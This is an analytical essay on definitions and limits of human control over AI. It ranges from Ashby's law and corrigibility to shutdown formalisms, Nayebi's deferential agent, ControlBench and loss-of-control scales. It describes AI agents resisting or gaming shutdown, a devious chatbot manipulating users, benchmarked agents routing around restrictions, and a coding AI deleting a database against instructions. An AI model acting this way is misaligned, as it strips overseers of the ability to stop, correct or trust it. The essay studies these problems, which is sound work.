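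According to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs many different responses to cancel many different disturbances. Suppose the weather warms a room above its target temperature by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, and a cooler has four settings, which lower the temperature by 1, 3, 5 or 7 degrees. If the cooler always picks the best setting, the room ends up either at the target or 1 degree above it. No other four settings would always give the same final temperature, because at least one setting would have to be used for two different amounts of warming, which would leave two different temperatures.

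Eight disturbances and four responses leave at least two outcomes, so control is impossible if it means always keeping the room exactly at the target. But if people are comfortable up to 3 degrees above the target, both outcomes are in the safe set, and having only four settings does no harm.

The law can also be used to prove that a system is unsafe. If the cooler had only three settings, and 0 and 1 were the only safe outcomes, it could handle at most six of the eight disturbances. In general, a regulator must sometimes fail if the disturbances outnumber its responses multiplied by the safe outcomes. This makes Ellen's question about possible and necessary control exact, at least for simple cases. To prove that an AI can't keep people alive, someone would have to show that the disturbances outnumber that product for the whole planet. Neither Ellen nor Petillo does this, and their weak definition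 of safety makes it harder, because people can survive in many different conditions.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. K is buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response. The room has 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 bit of variety left, or two outcomes. If thick walls made half of the disturbances indistinguishable from the other half, K would be 1, and four suitable settings could hold the temperature exactly.

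A popular version of the law leaves out K and says that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this is false in general. A bacterium has only two actions, making its random movements more or less frequent, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook effective controllers.

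Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed". The limit also applies to real regulators, which can only do worse because they learn about disturbances late and incompletely.

Conant and Ashby proved the good regulator theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), and people now cite it to support much larger claims. For example, *The Verification Gap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, includes it among the laws that make "absolute control" impossible, and says that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee.

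In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system produces an event, a regulator responds, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, as low as possible. They prove only that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event.

The proof takes two steps:

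1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers an event with one response and sometimes with another, and the two lead to different outcomes. If it used the response with the commoner outcome more often, its outcomes would become more predictable, so it wasn't optimal after all.
2. Therefore all the responses it uses for a given event lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them and lose nothing.

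This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. For the cooler, the rule begins "if the weather adds 1 or 2 degrees, use the first setting". Such a rule can be far simpler than the system, because the theorem allows it to give a million different events the same response, although the paper's abstract says that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which suggests a perfect match. For example, a power switch turns a machine off whatever the machine is doing. If people want the machine off, the best regulator flips the switch every time, and its model contains no information about the machine.

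The theorem also has little to do with safe sets. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that it concerns optimal rather than sufficient control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. Conant and Ashby begin with a definition much closer to safety, under which a good regulator keeps every outcome inside a set of good ones. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, the good outcomes are the hits. For the proof, they switch to measuring the entropy of the outcomes, where lower is better. By that measure, a hunter who always misses by exactly one metre does better than one who hits the bird in a different place each time.

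Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a broader theorem, that an observer can describe a regulator as if it were updating beliefs about its environment. But the model then depends partly on how the observer describes the regulator, and it may be trivial.

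**The information limit.** Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on what a controller gains by watching a system:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the most entropy a controller can remove from the system if it measures the system first. ΔH_open is the most it can remove without measuring, and I(X;C) is the information it gathers. So each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

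For example, a coin hidden under a cloth has one bit of entropy if heads and tails are equally likely. A controller that can only leave the coin alone or turn it over can't make the result more predictable without looking. One look provides one bit, which lets the controller make sure the coin shows heads. Touchette and Lloyd add that a controller needs no information if its actions can force different states into the same one, such as replacing the coin with a two-headed one.

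This limit matters for the group's argument because Petillo supports the fifth premise mainly with a point about prediction. He contrasts a gas, in which the random movements of atoms average out, with three bodies orbiting each other, where tiny errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI's simulations will soon be wrong.

But an unpredictable system can still be controllable. Take the doubling system from the first section, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with inputs between −1 and 1 and a safe set from −10 to 10. Two starting points that differ by 0.1 are 25.6 apart after eight steps if they receive the same inputs. The safe set is only 20 wide, so if an operator can't tell the two cases apart, at least one will leave it. Suppose instead that the operator learns one bit at each step, whether x is positive. If x starts between −1 and 1, choosing u = −1 when x is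 positive and u = 1 otherwise keeps it there forever. One bit per step is enough because the system adds only one bit of uncertainty per step.

Touchette and Lloyd derive the same kind of requirement for a chaotic system that engineers hold near a chosen point with small, repeated nudges. The world has far more variables, and an AI might not be able to gather information about all the important ones quickly enough. That would be a real limit, but someone has to measure it, because the failure of long-range forecasts doesn't show that it exists.

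Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also defines a system as perfectly controllable only if its final state is statistically independent of every outside source of noise. Hardly any real machines meet this standard, but many are safe without meeting it.

### Proof, evidence and conjecture

The first premise of substrate-needs convergence, that no system can completely sense and model its environment, is about as secure as such claims get. It is supported by the theorems above and by a proof, included in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, that nothing inside the universe can model the whole universe. The second premise, that self-modifying machinery has effects it can't foresee, is empirical, and it is easy to believe because ordinary software updates already have unforeseen effects.

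The claim about selection is that if parts vary, copy themselves and pass on their differences, the faster-growing ones spread unless something stops them. No fully autonomous AI exists yet, so nobody has been able to observe whether its parts would meet these conditions. Error-correcting codes can already copy data almost perfectly, which would leave very little variation for selection to act on. In the LessWrong discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, the group's side accepted that this works for individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, but replied that an aircraft's code isn't constantly changing. Learning changes an AI by design, so perfect copying wouldn't keep it the same.

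A commenter called Dakara gave humans as a counterexample, because evolution favours reproduction yet birth rates are falling. This shows that intelligent beings can defy selection for a while, but not that they can do so for ever, since any groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population.

The fifth premise, that the necessary control exceeds the possible control, is a conjecture. Petillo leaves its proof out of his essay and argues only that the theory is plausible. When a reader on LessWrong asked for a link to the proof, the person who replied gave none, asked for patience, and compared the situation to that of a mathematician whose proof uses an unfamiliar language. Petillo wrote in the same discussion that the mathematics was beyond him and that someone else was working on a proof. He makes a stronger claim in his short introduction, *Substrate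 Needs Convergence*, where he describes the theory as holding that machinery of this kind is impossible "in principle" to make compatible with biological life, so the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

Most objections on LessWrong were to this premise. One reader agreed that small errors are nearly inevitable but denied that they have to add up to a failure of the whole system. The reader argued that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and operating well within the systems' limits, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than we are. A defender of the theory replied that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to stricter controls.

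The example supports the theory less than it seems to. The plane landed safely and inspectors went on to check others of the same type, so a failure at one level didn't become a failure of the whole system. To cause human extinction, an error would also have to get past every later attempt to correct it.

Dakara proposed a hundred layers of defence, each of which would report and replace any layer that broke down, so that evolution would have to defeat all of them at once. The theory's defenders had already rejected this kind of answer because adding layers of control doesn't help if they are all built on the same wrong idea of what matters. They have a point, since a hundred thermometers will all fail to detect a poison. That is a reason to make the layers different from each other, but it doesn't prove that, in every possible set, all the layers would miss the same threat.

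Another reader suspected that the theory needs infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied this, and Landry spoke of near-total extinction within the next few hundred years, but neither derived a timescale. In the factory example, a 1% advantage takes about 700 generations to spread to half the network, while a 0.01% advantage takes about 69,000. Without measurements of such advantages, nobody can tell whether the danger would arrive in centuries or long after humanity would have died out anyway.

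Dakara also complained that the group's standard of control is too strict. By a strict enough standard, people don't even control where the chairs in their own rooms are, because a burglar might be moving them. Landry replied that he doesn't require perfect prediction. He relies on a theorem that no program can tell, even approximately and within a useful time, whether an arbitrary program has a given property. Like Rice's theorem, this only rules out a method that works for every program, and an AI that chooses which parts to build doesn't have to predict every part that anyone could build. Landry answered that nobody can predict what a learning system will turn into, but the theorem doesn't show that, so his answer again depends on the conjecture.

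The premises about machines and living things are empirical and weaker than Petillo suggests when he calls the incompatibility uncontroversial. Silicon melts above 1,400°C, a temperature that would kill people, but chip factories already operate near large cities because the deadly conditions stay inside the equipment. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally, but expects trouble from the innumerable other conditions they would need. An AI could also move its industry into space, as Dakara suggested. Petillo thinks keeping machines and living things apart would take constant vigilance, which again raises the question of how much control is possible.

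He also argues that the theory doesn't apply to humans, even though our industry grows at nature's expense too, because we depend on the biosphere and so have a reason to stop before we destroy it. Self-sufficient machines would have no such reason. Dakara replied that an AI could give itself one, for example with a mechanism that disables it if people come to harm. That mechanism would also have to survive selection, so the reply doesn't refute the theory, but our dependence on nature isn't guaranteed to stop us in time either.

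The simplest way to escape the argument's conclusion is for the AI to avoid the conditions it depends on. If the AI concluded that the theory was true, it could stop modifying itself, leave some essential jobs to people, or help humanity for twenty years and then shut down. Petillo warns that a shutdown might come too late, because it would favour whichever parts were hardest to switch off. His main reply is that if one AI limited itself, somebody else would build one without the limits. That could well happen, but it would be because developers compete with each other, which governments can do something about, and not because control is physically impossible.

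## Control as the power to correct and stop an AI

On one common view, people control an AI if they can always correct it, overrule it or switch it off, whatever it does the rest of the time. They don't need to foresee everything it will do if they can stop it when it goes wrong. This view requires less than Yampolskiy's explicit control, because the AI can refuse other orders and still count as controlled. It is compatible with delegated control as long as people can take the decisions back. The power to correct or stop an AI is hard to keep when the AI is more capable than the people who hold that power.

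### Corrigibility

The usual name for an AI that accepts this kind of control comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Their fuller definition has four parts:

- The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
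- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other AIs. Anything it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

An AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal would usually not be under control in this sense. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected score on some measure U. For almost any U, the agent will score higher if it keeps running and pursuing U, so even without any fear of death, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off or changing its goal. It would resist even if it understood that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal, because it chooses its actions by the goal it actually has.

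Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They want the agent to shut down if someone presses the button, and to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should also build only agents that obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job.

It is hard to remove the incentive to prevent a press without creating an incentive to cause one. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its task if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By giving up 1 point of its task score, it can change that chance to 10% or 90%. What it does depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

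- With 0 points for shutdown, leaving the button alone earns 5 points on average and making a press unlikely earns 8.1, so the agent obstructs its programmers.
- With 20 points, leaving the button alone earns 15 and making a press likely earns 18.9. The agent now tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.
- With 10 points, leaving the button alone earns 10, while making a press unlikely or likely earns 9.1 or 9.9. The agent leaves the button alone.

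Balancing the scores in this way is called *utility indifference*. The agent then loses nothing when the button is pressed, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 1 point, the agent won't repair it. It may also build other agents that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that met all their requirements, but they had not proved the problem unsolvable, and they called it "wide-open".

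They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button as a fix. The agent would still benefit from influencing its programmers, so it would look for ways to do it that the penalties didn't cover. They would rather build an agent that doesn't have this incentive.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes the reverse, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped people's control and reached its off switch, it would shut itself down and do no harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. The problem still seems serious, because people would have to keep the switch out of the AI's reach to get any work from it, and manipulating them would then be one of its remaining ways to get shut down.

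### Three formal definitions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replaced the informal definition of corrigibility with formal ones that depend on what an AI does and not on its intentions. In their model the AI acts, a person either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the AI responds. They measure how good the result is for the person, with 0 as a neutral level, and use three conditions:

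- *Obedience:* if the person asks the AI to shut down, it certainly does, and so does every AI it has created.
- *Vigilance:* the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with the AI stopped.
- *Caution:* shutting the AI down would leave the person at or above the neutral level on average.

An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant. It is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, whether or not they ask. It is *non-obstructive* if the person does at least as well with the AI as they would by shutting it down, and this would still be true if their values and behaviour changed.

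Carey and Everitt illustrate the differences with a chatbot. Half of its users enjoy talking to it. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who enjoys it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite.

An honest chatbot manipulates nobody and does what users ask. Half of the users get 1 and half get 0, so the average is ½. A devious chatbot manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so it stops for exactly the users who would rather not talk, and the average is again ½.

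Both chatbots are shutdown aligned, but the devious one isn't shutdown instructable because it never stops when a user asks. This matters if users come to care only about being able to stop the conversation, and get −1 if the chatbot continues after they ask it to stop and 0 otherwise. With the honest chatbot, they always get 0. The devious one still manipulates half of them into asking it to stop and then continues, so they average −½. They would do better to shut it down, so it is obstructive.

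Every shutdown instructable AI is shutdown aligned, because whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient AI complies. At all other times, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the person does at least as well as if they had shut the AI down from the start. They therefore end up no worse off than neutral, because caution means that shutting it down from the start would have left them at least that well off. Shutdown alignment and caution together are enough to guarantee this.

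Non-obstruction turns out to be equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the changes in people's values and behaviour don't make them less vigilant. The definitions therefore give different guarantees:

| Definition | Harm | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | No worse than neutral on average | People keep control if their values change |
| Shutdown alignment | No worse than neutral on average, if the AI is also cautious | No guarantee |
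| Non-obstruction | No worse than shutting the AI down | People keep control if their values change |

Non-obstruction gives a weaker guarantee against harm because it doesn't require caution. Suppose an AI takes over a city's power grid, and everyone comes to depend on it so heavily that the city would be 100 units worse off than neutral if the AI were shut down, and 50 worse off if it kept running. A vigilant mayor has no reason to ask for shutdown, so the AI can be perfectly obedient and non-obstructive and still harm the city. Caution prevents this by requiring that shutting the AI down never leaves people worse off than neutral.

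Even shutdown instructability only prevents harm on average. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI with this property could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if the cure benefited them more than the manipulation harmed them. Soares and colleagues' definition rules this out, because a corrigible AI doesn't try to manipulate its programmers.

Because constant supervision is impractical, some researchers would prefer an AI that knows what people want to one that waits for instructions, and they may consider shutdown alignment enough. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious AI that is uncertain enough about people's values, and doesn't simply shut down every time, can be shutdown aligned only if it keeps the person vigilant and obeys the requests that person actually makes. So an AI can safely ignore requests to stop only if it knows very well what people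 want, and a mistake in that knowledge is one of the main things people would need to correct.

Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on the person as well as the AI. A person who knows nothing about an AI can be vigilant by always asking it to shut down, but then they get no use out of it. To be vigilant and still benefit from the AI, they need to know a good deal about what it will do.

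Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that makes an AI pursue its task while meeting all three conditions, but testing for vigilance and caution directly requires knowing the person's true values. A company that knew those values could program the AI to serve them and would have much less need for an off switch. Even "shut down" needs a careful definition, because an AI may have handed its work to other systems, or may be running an electricity network that would fail if the AI suddenly stopped.

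### An agent built to defer

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent that doesn't need to know people's true values in order to be corrigible. Its own score is a weighted sum of five values, in descending order of weight:

1. *Deference:* it waits for approval instead of acting on its own or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access:* it leaves people as able to shut it down as they were before.
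3. *Truthfulness:* everything it tells them is true.
4. *Low impact:* it avoids actions that close off future options.
5. *Usefulness:* it does its task well.

The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure. For example, the weights could be 20, 8, 6, 5 and 1. The scores for deference, truthfulness and usefulness run from −1 to 1, and the other two run from −1 to 0. Acting without approval moves the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the agent's total by 40 points. The agent could gain at most 8 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 27 points on the other four values combined, so it waits for approval.

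Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best strategy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the off switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects and otherwise do its task. If a trained agent has learned the five values only approximately, its chance of failing is at most a fixed multiple of its errors.

Nayebi's result shows that corrigibility is a consistent goal, even for an agent that sees only part of its situation. But the agent defers because Nayebi has made deference worth more than everything else, so the result solves less than it may appear to. The hard part is training a real AI to have these values and measuring whether it does. Nayebi acknowledges this, but calls it a standard machine learning problem. For a superintelligence, this could be most of the alignment problem, because people would have to judge whether everything the AI told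 them was true.

Being corrigible also doesn't make an AI beneficial. Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. An AI that waits for approval will do harm if a careless person approves a harmful plan, while an AI that has disabled its off switch may happen to do good. Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's assumptions that people are vigilant and that shutdown is cautious to show that the five-value agent benefits people.

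Nayebi extends the proof to games with many rounds, in which the agent can create other agents that inherit its values. But the theorem's assumptions can hold only for extremely short-sighted agents. Let γ be the value the agent puts on a point in the next round relative to a point now, and let W be the sum of its weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task score. The theorem requires certain safety margins, which measure how far the higher values outweigh the lower ones, to exceed 2γW/(1 − γ). One of these margins is never larger than the fourth weight, and W is more than four times the fourth weight because each of the first three weights is larger than the fourth. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9.

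Even for an agent that hardly plans ahead, caring nine times as much about this round as the next, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure grows at least ninefold with each added round. For the same errors, the limit for ten rounds is over 400 million times the limit for one. Unless the errors are tiny, the limit soon exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, though the agent might still behave well for much longer.

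All of this assumes the agent still has its five values. Nayebi also considers a hacker who replaces them, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof works the same way as the HaltHarm proof of the containment theorem.

As with the gatekeeper's programs, the question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a checker can then answer it quickly, using random trials that reveal nothing about the agent except whether it is safe.

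The claim about speed seems to hold only if the checker is allowed to miss very rare violations. Suppose an altered agent guesses the answer to a hard puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Trial runs would almost never catch the misbehavior. To be certain that the agent can't misbehave, the checker would have to show that the puzzle has no answer.

Nayebi's paper shows that developers can design an agent that is provably corrigible in a simple game. It also shows that, under the same definition of corrigibility, no checker can recognise corrigibility in every possible agent. Developers who keep hackers out need only to design a corrigible agent, not to build such a checker.

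### Do today's agents yield?

In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (May 2026) applied a similar idea to agents built on language models, which can browse files, run commands and use other software. By *controllability* they mean that explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain an AI while it is running, and that the AI stays as useful as usual without such signals. This has little to do with controllability in control theory, which requires that inputs can steer a system into any state.

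Li and colleagues separate controllability from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean training a model to follow human preferences and safety policies. Training makes good behaviour more likely, but an agent that usually behaves well may still carry on when someone tells it to stop. Li and colleagues want control signals to take priority over the task, take effect in time, be binding rather than advisory, and remain in force over later steps. They also want people to be able to inspect how the system made its control decisions.

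ControlBench is a set of 900 high-risk tasks for testing current agents. Each gives the agent an objective and a restriction, and the agent fails if it continues towards the forbidden result. The tasks fall into six categories of equal size, including gathering information about internal systems and keeping unauthorised access to a computer. The main tests used the agent framework OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is no longer the company's newest model.

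The agent failed 63% of the time. Adding either of two sets of safeguards reduced this to 58% or 59%. On tasks about gathering internal information, it failed 93% of the time without safeguards and at least 90% with them. Agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language and then found another route to the same goal.

Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks with techniques for tricking models into misbehaving, then selected the ones with a real conflict over control, so their figures don't show that agents ignore 63% of stop orders in ordinary use. In many of the failures, the agent helped with a harmful request. A better-aligned model would refuse such a request without any stop signal, so the benchmark partly measures alignment, which Li and colleagues want to distinguish from controllability.

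The results do show that telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably stop it. If the instruction is just more text in the model's input, the model may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer between the model and its tools, which could block an action even if the model tried to continue. This would be a much more reliable off switch for today's agents, provided the agent can't tamper with or bypass it.

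### Aguirre's standard for superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, asks for much more than an off switch. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, defines "meaningful human control" by five properties:

- *Comprehensibility:* people can understand the system.
- *Goal modification:* they can change its goals.
- *Behavioural boundaries:* they can set limits on what it does.
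- *Decision override:* they can overrule its decisions.
- *Emergency shutdown:* they can switch it off.

A system must have all five, so an obedient superintelligence that nobody could understand would fail this standard even if it shut down whenever someone asked. Aguirre argues that control of a superintelligence to this standard is "essentially unattainable", for three reasons. First, control is adversarial, and the superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than the people trying to control it. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to control it meaningfully. Third, safeguards are undermined by competition between companies and countries, pressure to hand more decisions to AI, and the chance that AI will spread by itself.

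He accepts that people might in theory keep control by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding their abilities gradually. This would require developers to reverse most of their current priorities. His conclusion is therefore less absolute than Yampolskiy's, and is largely about what will happen if AI development continues as it is now.

His reasons don't all count equally against someone who only wants to be able to shut the AI down.

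The argument from conflict assumes that the AI resists. If it does, the argument is at least as strong against an off switch as against the other four properties, because an AI that can't be switched off can keep resisting everything else. In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Aguirre gives the same reason as Soares and colleagues for expecting an AI to resist shutdown, which is that staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. He adds that some existing AI systems have already tried to avoid shutdown in certain circumstances.

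But control doesn't have to be adversarial. A corrigible superintelligence would help people use the switch, and its greater intelligence would then make the switch more reliable. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can make a superintelligence corrigible. Nobody has shown how to do this, and nobody has proved that it can't be done. (There is also a research programme called AI control, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is trying to defeat the safeguards.)

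The argument from speed applies even to an AI that doesn't resist. Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or more than two weeks. In issue 435 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2025) explains that well-meaning employees would work around someone so rarely available and gradually transfer the executive's powers to themselves. Clark finds this quite persuasive.

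It is a strong argument against comprehensibility and decision override. The executive can't read every report or review every decision, however loyal the staff are. But the executive can close the company with one order, which works whatever the company is doing, like the power switch in the discussion of the good regulator theorem.

A slow executive may still give the order to stop too late. If a person takes ten minutes to notice a problem and press the button, a system running fifty times faster has had the equivalent of more than eight hours to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. This is true even if the agent stops as soon as anyone asks, because stopping it doesn't restore a deleted file that had no other copy.

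Making inaction the default can partly solve this problem. Nayebi's agent waits until someone approves an action, and an AI could also shut down automatically unless people renewed its permission to run. The slow executive then no longer has to react in time to prevent a disaster. But the company loses much of the benefit of its speed by waiting for the executive, who still has to know enough to decide what to approve. In Carey and Everitt's terms, speed threatens vigilance much more than it threatens obedience.

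**Competition and dependence.** Companies that make their AI wait for approval may lose business to companies that don't. Even without a hostile AI, this could leave people with off switches that they can't use without doing serious harm. Aguirre suggests that AI may become as hard to turn off as the internet, which doesn't resist being turned off. The AI that runs the power grid in the earlier example has this effect, and it violates caution even though it doesn't disobey anyone.

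This is a good reason to expect that people will lose the practical ability to stop AI, but it doesn't make shutdown impossible. A city can keep a second system ready to run its grid, and a government can require one, just as hospitals keep backup generators. An AI that spread by itself would be harder to deal with, because a button that stops one copy doesn't stop the copies on other people's computers. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, an AI that made such copies would be obedient only if they all shut down too.

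Aguirre's own answer is to avoid building the kind of AI that creates these problems. In the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes developing "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants governments to enforce this through limits on computing power, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and regulation that requires stronger guarantees of control as systems become more capable.

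## Control as people's ability to get the outcomes they choose

Some researchers define control by the outcomes people can bring about, whether or not they can command an AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of loss of control often leave control undefined. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. On this view, what people can do matters more than what they can make something else do. An off switch, for example, lets people stop an AI but doesn't get them food, medicine or anything else they want. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he can't cook.

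### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define a goal as a state of the world that someone wants, or a non-empty set of such states. The goal has to be attainable, which excludes travelling faster than light. The person must achieve it reliably, so someone who wins the lottery by luck wasn't in control of winning. It also can't be something that would happen whatever people did, so nobody controls the sunrise. The reliability required depends on the context, and Chin and colleagues leave it to whoever sets the goal, whereas Yampolskiy requires 100% certainty.

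They list four requirements for being in control, which a delivery company can illustrate:

1. *Setting and re-setting goals.* If a storm closes a road, the company has to be able to send the parcels by rail or postpone them.
2. *A working control loop.* The company has to find out what is happening, decide what to do and act, over and over again.
3. *Requisite variety.* Ashby's law applies to the company too, but only the responses it will actually use count. Spare trucks don't help if company rules keep them in the garage.
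4. *Aligned sub-goals.* The drivers' goals have to serve the company's goals wherever the two meet. If the company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan a parcel and keep it.

The last two requirements often conflict. For example, a driver who may choose any route can get around a closed road, but can also steal the truck.

Chin and colleagues agree with Yampolskiy that complete control is impossible. Their reasons are that any control loop can fail and no system has a response to everything. They find this much less alarming than he does, because people have never had complete control of anything and have often managed well enough.

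### Whose control, and at what level

Whether someone is in control depends on who they are and which of their goals is at stake. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured. The crew would have lost control of those compartments but not of the ship, and could probably have sailed on to New York. The iceberg ruptured five, so the crew lost control of the ship as well.

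Even then, the passengers could have kept control of what mattered most to them. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, they would probably all have reached New York, though late. Instead, the captain lost his ship and his life, and well over half of the passengers died. Those who survived lost control over when they arrived and what they brought, but still achieved their more important goals of staying alive and getting to America.

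So a proof that people can't control a certain AI doesn't show which of their goals they could no longer achieve. They might lose only the ability to direct the AI's work, or they might lose the ability to achieve any of their goals.

However, the definition doesn't determine how much control is enough. A cat that miaows until somebody feeds it has a goal and reliably achieves it, so it controls its dinner. It wouldn't if an automatic feeder fed it whatever it did. But the cat has no say in whether the family moves house. People who lived under a kind superintelligence could be in a similar position, with control over many small outcomes and no large ones.

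People could also count as being in control because they had stopped wanting anything difficult. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by treating it as a failure of control when someone replaces a goal with a worse one that threatens their higher goals, as when online videos draw a person into an extremist group. But this doesn't help if the person's highest goals have changed too.

### Ordinary failures and lasting ones

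By this definition, people lose control whenever they miss a train. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in this sense is ordinary and far older than AI, but argue that what matters is whether people can recover. Society carries on, for example, when companies damage goods or governments lose elections.

They compare this to stability in control theory. Suppose something knocks a system 1 unit off course. After ten steps, the error is below 0.001 if it halves at every step, and over 1,000 if it doubles, as in the doubling system from the first section. A traveller who misses a train and catches the next one is like the system whose errors shrink.

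This is a good answer, but it means that the important question is no longer whether people have lost control but how badly and for how long. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, try to measure this. They rate a loss of control by its *severity*, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and by its *persistence*, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

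- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. A coding AI that wiped a company's live database, despite instructions to change nothing, would probably belong here.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

To place real examples on the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They turned each cost into a score:

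score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $550 trillion therefore scores 100. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This threshold is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of which events count as national emergencies. The 12 scenarios, four of which end in human extinction, cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so none of them counts as a deviation.

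The weakness of the method is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. If an AI halted a payment network for an afternoon, at a cost of $2 billion, that would count as bounded loss of control, even though engineers ended it within hours. A program that spreads between computers and that nobody can ever remove would count as a deviation if it did only $1 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues think the two measures are close enough for the scenarios they plotted, and they invite others to find better ones. But Chin and colleagues' answer depends on persistence, which the scale doesn't yet measure separately.

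### Safety together with the benefits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a standard for success in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Like Yampolskiy, he wants people to be safe from superintelligence and to benefit from it. He calls these two goals Safety and Benefits:

- *Safety* means avoiding a loss of control.
- *Benefits* means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases.

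Someone solves the alignment problem if they achieve both goals while building superintelligent AI agents and learning to use those agents' main abilities safely. If they get the benefits another way, for example from narrower AI, they have *avoided* the problem, which he also considers a victory. The benefits goal requires only that people be able to get the benefits, so people who could use superintelligence to cure cancer but decide not to have still met it.

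Carlsmith's idea of losing control is much narrower than Chin and colleagues'. An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, such as resisting shutdown or escaping from a laboratory. People lose control if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and leave humans sidelined or dead, whether or not the AIs cooperate with each other.

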